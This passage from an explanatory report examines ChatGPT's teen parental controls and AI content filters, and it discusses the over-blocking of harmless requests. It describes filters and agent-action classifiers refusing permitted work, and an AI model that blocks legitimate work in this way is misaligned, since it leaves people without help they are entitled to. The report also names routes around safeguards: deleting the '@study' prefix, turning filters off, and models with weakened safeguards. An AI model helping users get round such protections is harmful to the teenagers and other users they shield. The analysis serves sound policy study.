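Several other settings are still less protective by default. According to the April notes, OpenAI uses teenagers' conversations to train its models unless someone turns this off. The teen version of ChatGPT also starts with long-term memory unrestricted. In Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay calls the absence of automatic protections "a major gap in safety". A parent who wants to limit memory must first persuade the teenager to link accounts.

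### Controls that are on but don't work

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can't read the teenager's chats, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out, so they depend on OpenAI's alerts to learn of a crisis. The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. When the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

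OpenAI disputes the test. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's explanation that linking accounts can take hours to work and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. If OpenAI is right, a family that links accounts during a crisis may get no alerts for the first few hours.

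A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that guides the student instead of giving answers. Testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message. The parent's setting stays on when this happens, just as a browser's warning feature stays on when a user clicks past a warning.

### How many families use the controls

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of linked accounts. In the April meeting, it spoke of "good engagement from families" but gave no figure. In August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the number of linked parents and teenagers among the facts they wanted from the company.

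The true share is probably low. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The Family Online Safety Institute found that, for every type of device, families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls. Few teenagers used Instagram's optional supervision, and linking ChatGPT accounts requires the same kind of cooperation between parent and child.

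According to OpenAI's first report on teenage use, in October 2026, in nearly half of the teenage conversations in which ChatGPT suggested a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. It is hard to tell from this whether the reminder works, because many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group.

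### When the filter blocks harmless content

A content filter over-blocks when it stops harmless text. Google gives medical and historical discussions of violence as examples of text with a low probability of being unsafe but a high severity score. A filter that blocks text when either score is high could therefore stop a history lesson about a massacre.

Neither Google's nor Microsoft's documentation gives a measured rate of over-blocking. The closest figures from 2026 are for classifiers that check the actions of coding agents. These classifiers blocked far more permitted actions in Yang and colleagues' tests than in Anthropic's own. They judge commands instead of prose, so their rates don't apply to content filters. But a similar gap is likely for content filters, because a test made of borderline cases will produce far more false alarms than everyday use.

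A low average error rate can also hide a serious problem for a few users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of all harmless requests, and all of these errors fall on the 2% of requests that concern drugs, injuries or weapons. A toxicologist who asks only about these topics would have a quarter of their requests blocked (0.5% ÷ 2%), while most other users would never notice the filter. In the model of one user and one setting, the toxicologist has a very high n and is the first to try to turn the filter off.

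A user may not find the right setting, because a trained refusal looks much like a filtered answer. A developer can tell them apart, since a blocked request to the Gemini API returns an error code and a refusal arrives as ordinary text. A developer who doesn't check might respond to complaints by turning off the filter, which would remove protection without stopping the refusals.

### Leaving instead of loosening

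A person who dislikes a filter can also switch suppliers. Browser users can do this too, but for a developer the filter may be the main difference between two otherwise similar models. Some developers choose an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own computers. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter. People also distribute versions of these models with weakened safeguards, so users can avoid even the safety behaviour trained into the original.

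Requiring a strict filter prevents less harm when developers can switch to a model without one. Suppose 100 developers find a filter too strict, and it stops 90% of harmful answers at the strict setting and 60% at a looser one. If the supplier lets them loosen it, the filter stops 60% of the harmful answers from their apps. If the supplier refuses, some will keep the strict setting and the rest will move to a model without a filter. The strict rule stops more harm only if fewer than a third of the developers leave, since two-thirds of 90% is 60%.

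This assumes that every developer's app produces the same amount of harmful content. Developers whose apps produce the most also have the most answers blocked and are probably the most likely to leave, which would make the strict rule work less well. But some developers keep a filter they would rather not have, because leaving may mean rewriting and retesting the app, paying for computers or accepting a weaker model.

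As with browsers, a supplier's own figures miss the people who have left.

### The case for each kind

Adjustable filters suit content whose harm depends on who is asking. Google's example is video game dialogue, where a developer may reasonably allow more violence. A hospital needs frank answers about overdoses, and a team building a hate speech detector needs samples of hate speech. No single threshold would suit both these customers and a children's homework app. A company with its own moderation system may want only the filter's scores, and Google offers a setting that rates each text but blocks nothing.

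Fixed blocks are easier to defend where the harm is severe and falls on people outside the conversation. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to generate child sexual abuse material, so a fixed block on it has almost no effect on honest users, and the people it should stop are the most eager to remove it. A fixed block also protects an app's users if the developer chooses bad settings or never opens the settings at all.

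Most disagreement is about the content in between, such as explicit fiction or detailed questions about poisons. Microsoft's approval process is a compromise for these cases because it can allow a legitimate use without giving everyone the same freedom. It would be better if customers could qualify by explaining what they need, whatever their relationship with the company. Google leaves the decision to the developer and relies more on the model's training. Nobody has published a comparison of harmful answers from similar apps under the two approaches, so it is unknown which prevents more harm.

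### What suppliers could publish

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to publish the share of customers who change their filters, though they could easily calculate it. Google receives developers' chosen Gemini thresholds with each request, Microsoft processes the applications to turn filters off, and OpenAI has a record of every linked account.

Without those counts, the defaults are the best guide to how many apps use the filters. Most apps built on recent Gemini models probably run with the adjustable filters off, because that is the default. Most apps on Azure probably run with them on, because few customers can turn them off. Neither inference shows what developers prefer. Firefox's experience with telemetry suggests that usage might reverse if the defaults were reversed.

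Google could learn more about developers' preferences by distinguishing explicit settings from defaults than by just counting active filters. A developer who explicitly sends "off" has made a choice, while one who sends no setting may not have known the setting existed. Google should also count customers and requests separately.

When the filter in Google's business version is set to "off", the default, it returns no scores, so developers can't see what it would have blocked. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google offers it only to some customers.
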